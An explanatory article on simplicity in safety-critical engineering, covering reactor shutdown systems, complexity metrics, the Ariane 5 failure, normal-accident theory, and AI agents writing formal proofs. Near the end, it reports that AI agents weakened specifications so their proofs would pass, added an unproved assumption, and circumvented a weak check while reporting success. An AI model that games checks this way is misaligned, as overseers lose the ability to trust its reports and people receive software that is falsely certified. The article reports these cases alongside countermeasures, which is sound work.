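# Simplicity in safety-critical engineering: how simple AI systems and robots should be

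## What do engineers mean by a simple system?

Simplicity is a long-standing principle of safety engineering because simple designs are easier to understand, test and prove correct. Engineers apply it most strictly to safety-critical systems, such as reactor shutdown equipment, aircraft flight controls and radiotherapy machines, whose failure can kill or injure people or do other grave harm. Builders of AI models and robots must now also decide how simple to make their systems, even though nobody fully understands many of them. Engineers use "simple" for several different properties, and a design can have one without the others.

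### Two ways of stopping one reactor

Sizewell B, a pressurised water reactor on the east coast of England, has two separate systems that can shut it down in an emergency. The primary system runs on software. The secondary system is hard-wired, meaning its logic is built into fixed circuits that nobody can reprogram. Littlewood, Bainbridge and Bloomfield (1998) examined both systems in *The use of computers in safety-critical applications*, a study for Britain's Health and Safety Commission.

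Both systems do the same basic job. Welbourne explains in *Safety Critical Software in Process Control and Nuclear Power* that a measuring channel compares a signal from the plant, such as the coolant temperature, with a threshold. If the signal has gone past the threshold, the channel votes for a trip, or automatic shutdown. If enough channels vote for a trip, the system releases the control rods, which drop into the core and stop the chain reaction. *Software safety assessment and the Sizewell B applications* (Betts and Welbourne, 1992) reports that both systems at Sizewell B have four channels and that two votes are enough for a trip.

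An engineer calls the hard-wired version simple because a person can check its logic completely. Each of the four channels either votes to trip the reactor or doesn't, which gives sixteen combinations. Eleven should trip the reactor and the other five should not, and a technician can test all sixteen in an afternoon.

Nobody can do that with the computerised version. It calculates quantities that no single sensor measures, such as the power density in the fuel and the misalignment of control rods (Wilson, *Writing software to control Sizewell B Nuclear Power Station*). The program has about 100,000 lines of code and roughly the same amount of configuration data. Littlewood and colleagues estimate that an average modern novel has 10,000 lines. They also consider an imaginary system with fifty sensors, each reading on a 100-point scale. It has 100^50 possible inputs, and testing them all at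 one per second would take some 10^92 years. Testing a sample helps less with software than with a bridge, because an engineer can usually assume that a bridge that holds ten tonnes will hold nine, but software that works on one input may fail on the next.

Wiring alone does not make a system simple. Littlewood and colleagues traced the advantage of hardware partly to habit, because hardware designers know that complexity harms reliability and so keep their circuits small, which leaves less room for mistakes. The circuits at Sizewell B, which form the secondary system, also do less than the software in the primary system. A minister told Parliament that the primary system would protect against all faults in the plant and the secondary system only against "the less unlikely faults" (Hansard, 1989). At Hinkley Point C, a newer British plant, the non-computerised safety system uses a first-of-a-kind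 platform that engineers designed for the site. Inspectors from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) visited in September 2024 to check how the project had dealt with non-conformances from its tests, according to ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2024).

### Faults, failures and redundancy

A fault is a defect in a system, such as a trip threshold that somebody has set too high. It may be harmless for years. It causes a failure, an event in which the system does not do what it should, when the coolant overheats and the channel registers no vote. A sound circuit can develop a fault as it wears out, but software does not wear out, so every software failure comes from a mistake in its design or code.

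Engineers look for faults through verification, which means showing by test, analysis or proof that a system meets its specification, the written statement of what it must do. The specification may differ from what people want of the system, and verification doesn't protect against that. Littlewood and colleagues judged that a high proportion of serious design faults begin with misunderstood requirements. For the same reason, they distinguished reliability from safety, because a protection system can meet its specification every time in a plant that is unsafe because the specification left out a hazard.

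Redundancy means having more than one part able to do the same job, so that the job still gets done if one fails. It is the reason for the four channels. It works well against parts that break at random, but badly against common-cause failure, in which redundant parts fail together for the same reason, such as an earthquake, a fire or a shared design mistake. Identical copies of a program, for example, all contain the same bugs. Pairing software with a hard-wired system of a different design lowers that risk but requires more equipment. Redundancy always makes a plant less simple if simplicity is measured by the number of parts.

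### Four properties under one word

Engineers often call a system simple when it has few parts, or when its parts interact so little that a problem in one seldom affects another. They may also mean that the system is easy to verify, or that a pilot, nurse or control-room operator finds it easy to use.

Making a system simpler in one way can make it more complex in another. Programmers routinely split a large program into modules small enough to understand. Wassyng, Lawford and Maibaum argued in *Separating Safety and Control Systems to Reduce Complexity* (2012) that this simplifies the modules but makes their interactions more complex, and that the complexity of modern systems often lies in those interactions. Multiplexing, which sends many signals down one shared cable, involves a similar tradeoff. It removes wires and connectors that could fail or burn, but signals that used to travel separately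 now share a path.

In a nuclear control room, an alarm system that is simple to verify can be hard to use. The simplest design gives each abnormal reading its own lamp, and a technician can test each lamp by forcing its reading out of range and checking that it lights. But a modern plant has up to 30,000 signals to display, by Welbourne's figure, and a serious upset lights so many lamps at once that engineers call it the Christmas tree effect. An operator then has little hope of finding the cause. A computerised display is much simpler to use, because it can rank the alarms, mask the irrelevant ones and help to locate the source of the problem. It is also harder to verify, because someone has to show that the software will not mask an alarm that matters, under any combination of readings. Littlewood and colleagues warned that wrong filtering of alarms could itself make a plant less safe.

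### Working definitions at NASA and the FAA

The *NASA Study on Flight Software Complexity* (Dvorak, 2009) defines the complexity of spacecraft software as how hard it is to understand or verify. By this definition, complexity depends partly on the people working with the software. Training lowers it because trained engineers understand more of the same code, which is why several of the study's recommendations concern education.

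Dvorak's team also divided complexity by its origin. Essential complexity comes from the task itself, so no design can remove it, while incidental complexity comes from design choices and could be removed by better ones. Littlewood and colleagues had made nearly the same distinction a decade earlier, between "unavoidable" and "unwarranted" complexity. At Sizewell B, for example, the designers made the protection software highly configurable so that future plants could reuse it. Shutting down the reactor did not require this configurability, which made the program harder to analyse and understand.

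Wassyng and colleagues conjectured that complexity obeys a kind of conservation law: no rearrangement of a program can make it less complex than the problem it solves. Engineers can, however, simplify the problem by dropping features, accepting fewer inputs, relaxing timing requirements or providing only a rudimentary user interface. They can also cut error handling, but that comes close to oversimplification, which means leaving out something needed to do the task safely.

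So the boundary between essential and incidental complexity depends on someone's judgment about which requirements to keep. Dvorak's team treated complexity as essential if it followed from vetted requirements, but they also found that requirements nobody had justified had made flight software needlessly complex. However, cutting a requirement may only shift work to the people who operate the spacecraft.

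The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, defines simplicity for individual custom chips in its advisory circular AC 20-152A, *Development Assurance for Airborne Electronic Hardware* (2022). A manufacturer should call a device simple only if a comprehensive combination of deterministic tests and analyses can ensure that it performs correctly, without anomalous behaviour, under all foreseeable operating conditions. Every other device is complex. To classify a device, the manufacturer considers the number and simplicity of its functions and interfaces, the independence of its design blocks, and the number of clocks, states and state transitions. The FAA sets no numerical limits on these and treats them as evidence about whether complete verification is feasible. A simple device needs less documentation, but the manufacturer must still verify every function.

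By analogy, the sixteen-case vote at Sizewell B would easily meet this definition. A program with 100^50 possible inputs could meet it only if analysis covered everything that testing could not. The FAA adds that an item made entirely of simple items may itself be complex, which fits what Wassyng and colleagues argued about modules. The definition is weak because it covers only "foreseeable" conditions, so a device can be classed as simple even if nobody has considered or tested some of the conditions it could encounter.

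### Putting a number on complexity

The FAA's criteria call for judgement, and many engineers would rather have a number. Among the most widely used is cyclomatic complexity, which Thomas McCabe introduced in 1976 as a count of the independent paths through a piece of code. The analyst draws the code as a graph, with a node for each step and an edge for each possible move from one step to another, and then calculates:

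cyclomatic complexity = edges − nodes + 2

Suppose a piece of code checks the temperature, trips the reactor if the reading is too high, and ends. Its graph has three nodes (check, trip, end) and three edges (check to trip, check to end, trip to end), so its complexity is 3 − 3 + 2 = 2. Adding a pressure check with its own trip after the temperature check gives the graph five nodes and six edges, which raises the complexity to 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. Each further yes-or-no check adds one.

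NASA's *Cyclomatic Complexity for Safety-Critical Software* requires every safety-critical component to have a cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through its code, of 15 or lower. The project manager or a technical authority can waive the limit after reviewing the excess and giving reasons. NASA argues that more paths need more tests, and that the functions with the highest scores tend to contain the most defects. The limit of 15 is partly a convention, and NASA cites "substantial corroborating evidence" for a stricter limit of 10 in its guidance.

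Code with a low score can still be hard to test fully, and it can still be wrong. The fragment with two checks scores 3 but has four routes through it, because each check can go either way. Fourteen such checks in a row score 15, which just meets NASA's limit, but they create 2^14, or 16,384, possible routes. Fifteen well-chosen tests can exercise every branch and still miss nearly all the combinations. The score also doesn't depend on what the code computes. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because of a mix-up between metric and imperial units, and a wrong conversion factor adds no branches. A programmer can also lower a score by splitting one function into two, but some of the complexity then lies in the link between them, which neither score includes.

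Links between components were what the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University set out to count. The FAA had asked it for a way to tell when an aircraft's electronics are too complex for anyone to assure their safety. Sheard, Konrad and colleagues (2017), in *Definition and Measurement of Complexity in the Context of Safety Assurance*, proposed a measure called error-propagation complexity, which is the number of ways an error in one component can spread to another. Each of those ways may need its own argument in the safety case, the body of reasoning and evidence that a system is safe enough, so the count should rise in step with the reviewers' workload. The formula is a sum over every operating mode, every component and every point at which an error can leave a component:

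error-propagation complexity = sum of (kinds of failure that can leave × components they can reach)

Sheard and colleagues calculated a score of 34 for a braking system with 20 components. Four of the components are partitions of a processor. Each partition has one exit point, two kinds of failure that can leave through it and one component that those failures can reach, so the four partitions add 4 × 1 × 2 × 1 = 8 to the score. The wheel adds nothing because no error spreads from it.

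The formula has no term for complexity inside a component. It also understated the difference when the team compared a stepper-motor controller for an engine with an elegant redesign. The redesign scored only about 6% lower, although the original takes 100–200% more effort to review.

Sheard and colleagues estimated that a system becomes too complex to assure at a score of about 6,400 on pessimistic assumptions and 21,000 on optimistic ones. They based this boundary on how much six reviewers, roughly half the staff the FAA had for the Boeing 787, could review in eight years. They warned that many of their inputs were speculative, and the exact figures deserve little weight. Their method is more instructive because it ties the boundary to the number of reviewers. If the FAA doubled that number, a system that had been too complex to assure might no longer be, even if the system hadn't changed.

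Wassyng and colleagues concluded that no measure of programming complexity had achieved significant success, and that practitioners mostly fall back on counting lines of code, which has well-known weaknesses.

### "As simple as possible, but no simpler"

Engineers often sum up their aim in a maxim they credit to Albert Einstein: everything should be as simple as possible, but no simpler. The wording is probably not Einstein's. Strassler, in *Chapter 1, Endnote 2*, follows earlier researchers in tracing it to the composer Roger Sessions, who recalled the remark in the New York Times on 8 January 1950, apparently as a paraphrase. The nearest known statement by Einstein comes from a lecture at Oxford on 10 June 1933, published as Einstein (1934), *On the Method of Theoretical Physics*. He said the goal of theory is to make its basic elements "as simple and as few as possible without having to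 surrender the ...".

With that condition, a physicist knows fairly definitely when to stop simplifying, because some measurement will not fit a theory that is too simple. A designer, however, has to allow for events that have not happened yet, and may discover only through an accident that the design left one out.

The maxim also leaves open who should find the system simple and how to measure simplicity. The hard-wired system at Sizewell B may be about as simple as a shutdown system can get for the person who verifies it. It would be too simple as the plant's only protection, because it does not cover the rarer faults. Alongside the computer, it is one more system to build, test and maintain, so an engineer who judged simplicity by counting parts would leave it out.

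## Why are simpler systems expected to be safer, and are they?

Engineers usually expect a simpler system to be safer for four reasons: it has fewer parts that can break, people can see whether its design is right, they can test it completely, and it has fewer functions that can go wrong. Each reason holds only under certain conditions, and few data directly link simplicity to accident rates. AI agents, which are models that use tools over many steps to reach a goal, have begun to write mathematical proofs about programs too complex to test completely, which weakens the case for keeping programs simple.

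### Fewer parts to break

Suppose a machine needs all of its 1,000 parts, and each part has a 0.9999 chance of surviving a mission. If the parts fail independently, the machine's chance of surviving is the product of all 1,000 chances:

0.9999^1000 ≈ 0.905

The machine therefore fails on nearly one mission in ten, although each part fails on only one in 10,000. With 100 parts it would fail on about one mission in a hundred.

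The calculation covers only machines that need every part. If the designer adds a second complete set of 1,000 parts that can do the job alone, the machine has twice as many parts but fails only if both sets fail, which happens on about 0.9% of missions instead of 9.5%. Common-cause failures reduce that gain. If one in ten of the failures that stop one set also stops the other, the figure rises to about 1.7%, still less than a fifth of the original. So the number of parts is a fair guide to reliability only when comparing designs that arrange their parts in the same way.

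The calculation fits software badly, because lines of code do not wear out. A program's reliability depends on how often, during a mission, it receives an input that it handles wrongly.

### A design that people can check

The best-known argument for simple software comes from *The Emperor's Old Clothes*, the Turing Award lecture by the computer scientist Tony Hoare (1980). He said a designer can make a program either "so simple that there are obviously no deficiencies" or so complicated that there are no obvious ones. He thought the first way was far more difficult.

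Hoare had learned this from a failure of his own. In the 1960s he ran a large software project at the computer manufacturer Elliott Brothers. Nobody had added up how much memory the new software would occupy, and it left no room in the machine for the customers' programs. The new compiler, which translates a program into machine instructions, handled two characters a second, where the old one had managed about a thousand. The company abandoned the project after more than thirty person-years of work. A senior manager told Hoare that he had let his programmers do things that Hoare himself did not understand. Afterwards Hoare refused any feature that would take more than three months or that he did not understand, and within a year his department had recovered.

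That is one manager's experience with late software, not dangerous software, and he changed several things at once, including the size of the teams and how often they spoke to customers. The mechanism is still plausible, because a reviewer who can't follow a design can't find its mistakes. *Kode Vicious Plays in Traffic*, a 2020 advice column for programmers, makes simplicity the first principle of safety-critical design for a similar reason, which is that people are bad at understanding both complexity and risk.

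Hoare thought a program could be simple without being short. In 1963 he had proposed relaxing an ALGOL 60 rule that made programmers declare every variable before using it. His colleagues refused because the extra text caught errors. If a programmer mistypes a name, the compiler finds no declaration for it and rejects the program. Without the rule, the compiler may treat the misspelling as a new variable and carry on. Hoare came to agree with them. His own compiler also added a check each time a program looked up an entry in an array. He later offered customers a way to switch the checks off, and they unanimously declined.

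Even a very short program can contain a bug that its readers miss. Binary search, which finds an entry in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the range where it could be, takes about a dozen lines. Joshua Bloch, who wrote the version in Java's standard library, reported in 2006 that it had contained a bug for about nine years. The program found the middle of a range by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum. In a list of more than about a billion entries, that sum could be too large for the computer's integers. Bloch had followed a textbook whose author had proved the method correct, but the proof treated integers as if they had no upper limit.

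### Testing every case

Testing can find mistakes without relying on someone to spot them, but only a small system can be tested completely. A program that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs, or about 1.8 × 10^19. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take about 585 years. If 16-bit numbers are precise enough for the job, there are only 2^32 possible inputs, and testing them all at the same rate takes about 4.3 seconds. But if the 16-bit program has memory, so that its output also depends on the previous pair of numbers, the tester has to try every pair after every possible previous pair, which brings the total back to 2^64.

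The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) uses this difference in its guidance on digital safety systems. Its *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (BTP 7-19, 2024) focuses on common-cause failure from a hidden design defect. An applicant who wants to install a digital system has to address that risk. One way is to build parts of the system differently, so that they don't share defects. Another is to test the system so thoroughly that the NRC's reviewers can stop considering the failure.

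For that testing, the applicant must try every possible combination and sequence of inputs, except unused inputs that the system can force to a defined safe state. The applicant must test continuously varying signals, such as temperatures, over their whole operating range and beyond both ends. The tests must also cover every path through the logic and every change from one operating state to another, and every output must match a result that the engineers specified beforehand. The tested system must accurately represent the one installed in the plant.

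The NRC sets no limit on complexity and gives no credit for simplicity itself. It says testing can expose hidden defects "provided the design is simple enough to allow such testing", but that engineers generally cannot test digital systems fully, apart from a few relatively simple designs. In effect, an applicant can either use a system simple enough to test fully or get a more complex one approved in another way, for instance by adding a separate backup of a different kind or by showing that the plant could withstand the failure.

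Even a complete test cannot catch an error in the specification, so the NRC relies on careful development and hazard analysis to address such errors. When engineers cannot test a system completely, they have to test a sample of cases, and passing those tests is weak evidence that very rare failures won't occur.

### What is absent cannot fail

In the chemical industry, the argument for simplicity is that designers can make a plant safer by leaving hazards out. Trevor Kletz, a safety adviser at the British company ICI, made this argument in a lecture published in 1978 as *What You Don't Have, Can't Leak*. Four years earlier, an explosion at a plant in Flixborough, England, had killed 28 people. The plant held a large stock of hot, flammable cyclohexane because only a small part of it reacted on each pass through the process. Kletz wanted designers to remove such hazards by keeping less of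 a dangerous substance, replacing it with a safer one or running the process under milder conditions, whereas most companies added alarms, valves and procedures. He called his approach inherently safer design. After a leak of methyl isocyanate killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India, in 1984, Kletz pointed out that the substance was only an intermediate in making a pesticide, and that storing it was convenient but not necessary.

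*The mindset for safety-critical systems design* (Morgan, 2018), a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, applied the same principle to software: "Whatever is not there cannot go wrong". Morgan's example was a ventilator for newborn babies that ran on a version of Windows, although ventilation is a timed cycle that needs no operating system. Morgan complained that engineers readily quote the advice to make each function simple but forget to ask whether they need the function. Dvorak found a similar problem with ready-made software. Commercial packages often arrive at NASA with features that nobody there wants, and these complicate testing because they interact with the wanted ones.

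The standard example is the first flight of the European rocket Ariane 5, on 4 June 1996. Its guidance units contained a function that aligned them before launch. On the older Ariane 4, engineers had let it run for about the first 40 seconds of flight, so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. Ariane 5 did not need this, but its engineers reused the software unchanged.

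The new rocket gained horizontal speed much faster than the old one. About 37 seconds after lift-off, the alignment function produced a number too large for its 16-bit integer, and the guidance unit shut itself down. The backup unit ran identical software and had failed in the same way a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their limits. The rocket veered off course, began to break up and destroyed itself. The inquiry board, led by the mathematician Jacques-Louis Lions, recommended that no software function should run in flight unless it is needed.

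The board's report also contains evidence for the opposite lesson. The engineers had identified seven variables that might overflow but protected only four, to limit the load on the processor. The rocket therefore lacked a check it needed, in addition to carrying an unnecessary function. The engineers had kept that function, the alignment function, partly because they thought it unwise to alter software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Removing a function changes the software, and somebody has to verify the result.

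The guidance software was written in Ada, a language that Hoare had criticised in his lecture sixteen years earlier for its many unnecessary features. He named exception handling, the mechanism for dealing with errors while a program runs, as a dangerous one. An exception that the software did not handle shut down both guidance units. The language was not wholly to blame, because the specification called for a shutdown in such a case.

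### Are accidents inevitable in complex systems?

A combination of decisions that each looked reasonable led to the loss of Ariane 5. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed a theory about such combinations in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve there stuck open, but the control room indicator showed only that the controls had signalled it to close. The operators misread the state of the reactor and cut back its emergency cooling.

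Perrow classified systems by their interactive complexity and their coupling. In a system with interactive complexity, parts affect one another in ways the designers did not plan and the operators cannot readily see. In a tightly coupled system, one event follows another so quickly and rigidly that nobody can step in. A dam is tightly coupled, but its parts interact in straightforward ways. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so a problem in one department rarely brings down another. Perrow placed nuclear plants high on both scales. He argued that in such systems a few small failures will eventually combine in a way nobody foresaw and spread before the operators understand them. He called these accidents "normal" because they follow from the structure of the system, not because they happen often.

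The theory gives a reason to be wary of safety devices, since each one is another part that can interact with the rest. At Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, the builders added zirconium plates inside the reactor vessel as a late safety measure. In 1966 a plate came loose and blocked coolant flow, and some of the fuel melted.

Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, reached a more hopeful view by studying organisations that seldom had accidents. They spent time on US Navy aircraft carriers and in air traffic control centres, which are complex and leave little time to correct mistakes. They credited the good record of these "high-reliability organisations" to constant training, overlapping checks and letting the person closest to a problem act on it, whatever their rank. If they were right, good organisation can make up for much technical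 complexity. Scott Sagan tested both views against the history of American nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that an apparently excellent record had hidden a series of near-accidents, and judged that Perrow's theory explained them better.

In *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (2009), Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued with Nicolas Dulac, Karen Marais and John Carroll that both sides used ambiguous key concepts and confused safety with reliability. Littlewood and colleagues had also distinguished the two. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because the jolt of its legs unfolding produced a false touchdown signal. The software responded as written and cut the engines about 40 metres above the ground, so more reliable parts would not have helped. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control, in which designers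 work out when each command could be dangerous and add constraints to prevent that. The NRC names her method, system-theoretic process analysis, in BTP 7-19 as one way to find design errors.

Perrow's claim is hard to test, because a plant that has run safely for forty years could still have an accident. His distinction still helps designers. On his account, removing a part does little good unless it also removes an interaction, and a new safeguard helps most when it shares nothing with the system it protects. Leveson's objection weakens the stronger claim that accidents are inevitable, because designers can change how much a system's parts interact and how much time its operators have.

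### What defect records show

Programmers make mistakes at a fairly steady rate, so larger programs tend to contain more of them. Dvorak reports that an exceptionally good development process can reduce defects to about one per 10,000 lines of code. At that rate, a program of a million lines, about the size planned for NASA's Orion spacecraft, would contain about 100 defects, and some of them would show up during the mission. The primary protection program at Sizewell B, with 100,000 lines, would contain about ten. In some areas of NASA, flight software grows tenfold every ten years, so engineers would have to cut the defect rate by 90% each decade to keep the number of defects constant.

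Such figures concern size. NASA has unusually good data on a separate question, whether tangled code is worse than straightforward code of the same length. The data come from Monte, the software NASA uses to plan and navigate deep-space missions. For 2,477 of its files, containing 413,275 lines of code, engineers recorded the length, the cyclomatic complexity, the number of defects and the hours spent fixing them. Files with higher complexity had more defects, and both defects and repair effort rose notably above a complexity of 15, NASA's limit for safety-critical components. But complexity predicted defects no better than the number of lines did, and the analysis was not designed to show that complexity causes defects.

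Khaled El Emam and colleagues had found something similar in *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-Oriented Metrics* (2001), which compared several measures of complexity with the faults in each class, or unit of code, of a large C++ telecommunications program. The measures seemed to predict faults, as earlier work had reported, but the association disappeared once the team allowed for class size. Long classes score high on most measures of complexity and also have more room for mistakes.

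This result weakens the case for simplicity less than it might seem to. If a complicated design forces programmers to write more code, then complexity does some of its harm through size, and correcting for size hides that harm. However, the records suggest that engineers gain more from having less code than from lowering a complexity score while the amount of code stays the same.

None of these studies counted accidents, and a misspelled menu and a missing shutdown command can each count as one defect. Aviation shows why we should be cautious about drawing conclusions about safety from defect counts. According to Dvorak, software provided 8% of a military pilot's functions in 1960 and 80% in 2000. Airliners also took on far more software over those decades, while their rate of fatal accidents fell by more than 90%. Better engines, radar and training account for much of that fall, but some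 of the added software warns pilots that they are about to hit a mountain, so complexity that serves a purpose can be worth the defects it brings.

### Proofs written by AI agents

Formal verification can overcome the limits of both testing and human readers. Engineers write the specification in mathematical notation, and someone constructs a proof that the program meets it for every possible input. A program called a proof checker then confirms each step. Hoare traced the idea to a talk Alan Turing gave in 1949. Turing proposed that programmers attach definite assertions to a long program so that another person could check them one at a time, much as writing down the carries makes a long addition easier to check. With a proof checker, nobody has to read the proof, so in principle the program doesn't have to be simple enough for a person to follow.

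For decades, proofs took so much labour that only small, simple programs were worth verifying. The landmark was seL4, an operating-system kernel, which is the core program that manages memory and shares the processor among other programs. Gerwin Klein and colleagues described its verification in *seL4* (2009). The kernel had about 8,700 lines of C, and the proof had about 200,000 lines. The work took about 20 person-years, with 11 spent on the kernel's proof and the rest on reusable tools and methods. The team also restricted the design to make the proof easier, so the verified kernel runs on a single processor core and allows interrupts at only a few points.

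Seventeen years later, two researchers at MIT verified a kernel of similar size in 102 days. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) describes how they used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to verify xv6, a teaching kernel of 6,657 lines. The agents wrote most of the 1.6-million-line proof, and the subscriptions cost less than $3,000, not counting rented computers. Nobody had designed xv6 to be verified. It runs on several cores at once, and the proof covers the compiled program, including power cuts and the order in which the cores read memory. The researchers also found eleven bugs in xv6, including some that would crash it. The comparison between the two projects is rough because they did not prove the same properties. The xv6 theorem rules out wrong behaviour, but the kernel could still stop responding or leak data between processes.

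Other teams have verified far more code. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years. According to the Russian technology site OpenNET, in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the agents turned the libraries' existing tests into specifications and then proved that no input of up to 64 megabytes could cause a memory error. The proofs total about 180 million lines. An input of that size has more than 500 million bits, so there are over 2^500,000,000 possible inputs, and testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them.

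AI agents have acquired this skill only recently. In 2025, Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reported that Claude Code could complete many difficult proof steps but needed a human "project manager". By July 2026, *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* described handing whole lemmas, the intermediate results of a proof, to an off-the-shelf coding agent. Results on the designs of real systems are more mixed. In *TLAPS-Bench* (2026), a set of properties for agents to prove about such designs, the best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, proved 31 of the 70 that it attempted. With the same tools, agents also proved properties of memory hardware and fault-tolerant networks that nobody had proved before.

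These results seriously weaken the argument that a program must be simple enough to test completely. They do less to weaken the argument that it must be simple enough for people to understand, because the agents had trouble with complexity too. On the xv6 file system, the agents reasoned directly about the raw contents of disk blocks, and their specifications became so long and fragile that they could not finish. They succeeded after Kaashoek and Zeldovich made them describe the disk in terms of files and directories. The agents were good at filling in proofs but poor at inventing such abstractions, so people still did much of the simplifying.

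The proof checker must also be trustworthy, so engineers have traditionally kept it small. AI agents nevertheless found flaws in the checker at the core of Lean, a widely used proof system, as its creator reports. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (De Moura, 2026) describes a response similar to the two shutdown systems at Sizewell B. Lean now comes with four additional checkers, and a cautious user can run a proof through all of them. Claude wrote one under close supervision and proved it consistent. Another is a translation of that checker into a different programming language, in case the first language's own software contains a bug. The system now has more parts, but a false proof would have to get past several checkers that are unlikely to share a defect.

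### Why a person must be able to read the specification

A proof, like a test, cannot show that the specification is right. *The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) gives examples from security software that AI agents wrote and verified in SPARK, a version of Ada restricted to make proof easier. One program that encoded data for a new type of cryptography was correct for only one of the parameter sets it was meant to support. Another derived its keys from values in the wrong order. Both passed the prover. Weaker methods, namely known test cases, trials against other people's software, and human review of the specifications, revealed the errors that proof missed.

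Specifications are hard to get right, even for experts. Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) audited CLEVER, a benchmark for programs that come with proofs, and found arguably wrong reference specifications in 80 of its 161 entries. CLEVER's developers had accepted all of them. In 1965, Hoare's team concluded that an unclear specification is among the surest signs of a deficient program, and that one person should design the specification and the program together.

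Another risk is that agents may weaken a specification to make the proof easier. Early in the xv6 project, agents sometimes changed what a function had to do so that its proof would go through. One agent worked around a bug, without noticing it, by altering the kernel and adding an unproved assumption. *The Prover Is the Judge* likewise describes an agent that circumvented a weak check and reported success. To address this, *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) protects the specifications from the agents and trusts an agent or solver only when a verified checker accepts its certificate. It concludes that "the specifications are where human attention now belongs".

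Agents can help review a specification, as they did for Kaashoek and Zeldovich, but somebody still has to read it to judge whether it describes what people want. That is feasible only if the specification is reasonably short and clear. The main theorem about xv6 depends on 4,627 lines of definitions. About 1,600 of those lines state what may appear on the screen, and most of the rest describe the machine. A further 21,000 lines, adapted from a published model, define how the processor behaves. Someone checking the theorem carefully therefore has at least as much to read as someone reading the kernel, although the description of the machine could be reused for other kernels. Anthropic's requirement that no input should cause a memory error is much easier to understand, but meeting it guarantees much less, since a medical pump with no memory errors can still deliver the wrong dose.

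Kaashoek and Zeldovich nearly missed a serious gap in their own proof. They believed they had proved that the file system would survive a crash, but the theorem was worthless because it assumed that the computer always restarted with a fresh copy of the original disk rather than the disk as the crash had left it. An agent had recorded the problem in a design document, as one bullet point in a long list of irrelevant details, but the researchers had not read the document to the end. The project's notes came to more than 165,000 lines. The researchers learned of the gap when they told an agent to file away the finished projects and it replied that this one was not finished.

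## When does simplifying a design make it less safe?

Simplifying a design makes it less safe if the simpler version can no longer handle a situation that matters. It can also do harm by leaving a difficulty to someone less able to deal with it, such as a pilot with a few seconds to react. Both problems contributed to the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, and American regulators are investigating whether Tesla's camera-only cars have similar problems.

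### How simple can a controller be?

The law of requisite variety, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), limits how simple a controller can be. The controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances that require different responses.

Suppose a storm adds between one and six litres of water to a tank, in whole litres, and a controller then drains some water to restore the level. With six drain settings, it can cancel any storm. A designer who wants a simpler machine keeps only two settings, which drain 2 litres and 5 litres. The controller can then do no better than this:

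| Water added (litres) | Best setting (litres) | Error in the level (litres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | +1 |
| 4 | 5 | −1 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 |
| 6 | 5 | +1 |

Six disturbances and two responses leave three possible outcomes. No other pair of settings would leave fewer, because a single setting never gives the same result for two different storms. Whenever that is true, the following holds:

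number of outcomes ≥ number of disturbances ÷ number of responses

Nobody can tell from a design alone whether it is too simple, because that also depends on what harm its errors would do. Reducing six settings to two removes only incidental complexity if an error of one litre does no harm, but it oversimplifies the design if one extra litre floods a pump.

The law also explains why some protection systems can be very simple. The voting logic at Sizewell B has sixteen possible inputs but needs only two responses, because all eleven dangerous combinations require the same response, a shutdown. An aircraft in flight has no single response that is safe in every emergency, so its controls need a greater variety of responses.

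A controller must also be able to tell the disturbances apart. Six drain settings are little use if the gauge shows only "wet" or "dry". Removing a sensor can therefore leave a controller with fewer useful responses, even if every motor and valve remains. Alternatively, the designer can do what Kletz recommended for chemical plants and reduce the number of disturbances, for example by putting a lid on the tank.

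Ashby's law sets only the minimum number of responses a controller needs. A controller with more than enough responses can still select the wrong one, and engineers have to verify every response they add.

### Complexity that makes a system robust

Marie Csete and the control theorist John Doyle argued in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity* (2002) that much of the complexity in advanced technology and living cells has little to do with basic function. It provides robustness, the ability to keep working when parts fail or conditions change.

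A car can lap a dry test track without airbags, anti-lock brakes, wipers or a spare tyre. An engineer who removed them one at a time and drove a lap after each removal would notice no difference, and might conclude that they were useless. Similarly, only about 300 of the roughly 4,000 genes in the bacterium *E. coli* are essential in a well-fed laboratory culture. Many of the others help it to survive hunger, heat or poisons that it doesn't meet in the laboratory.

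Simplifying a machine can make it less safe because the parts that look most dispensable may be there for emergencies. Tests under normal conditions cannot reveal what those parts do under abnormal ones.

Complexity that protects a system against the disturbances its designer expected may do nothing about others or make them worse, as the loose safety plate at Fermi 1 did. In 1999 Doyle and the physicist Jean Carlson modelled a forest whose owner wants as much timber as possible but has to limit fires. The best plan puts many firebreaks where sparks usually land and few elsewhere. The forest then loses little to ordinary sparks, but a spark in an unusual place can burn a huge area. Doyle calls such systems "robust yet fragile".

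Doyle's argument is hard to test, because a clever engineer can think of an emergency in which almost any part would help. It is more useful as advice to find out which disturbance a part handles before removing it than as a general defence of complex designs.

### How often is the problem missing code?

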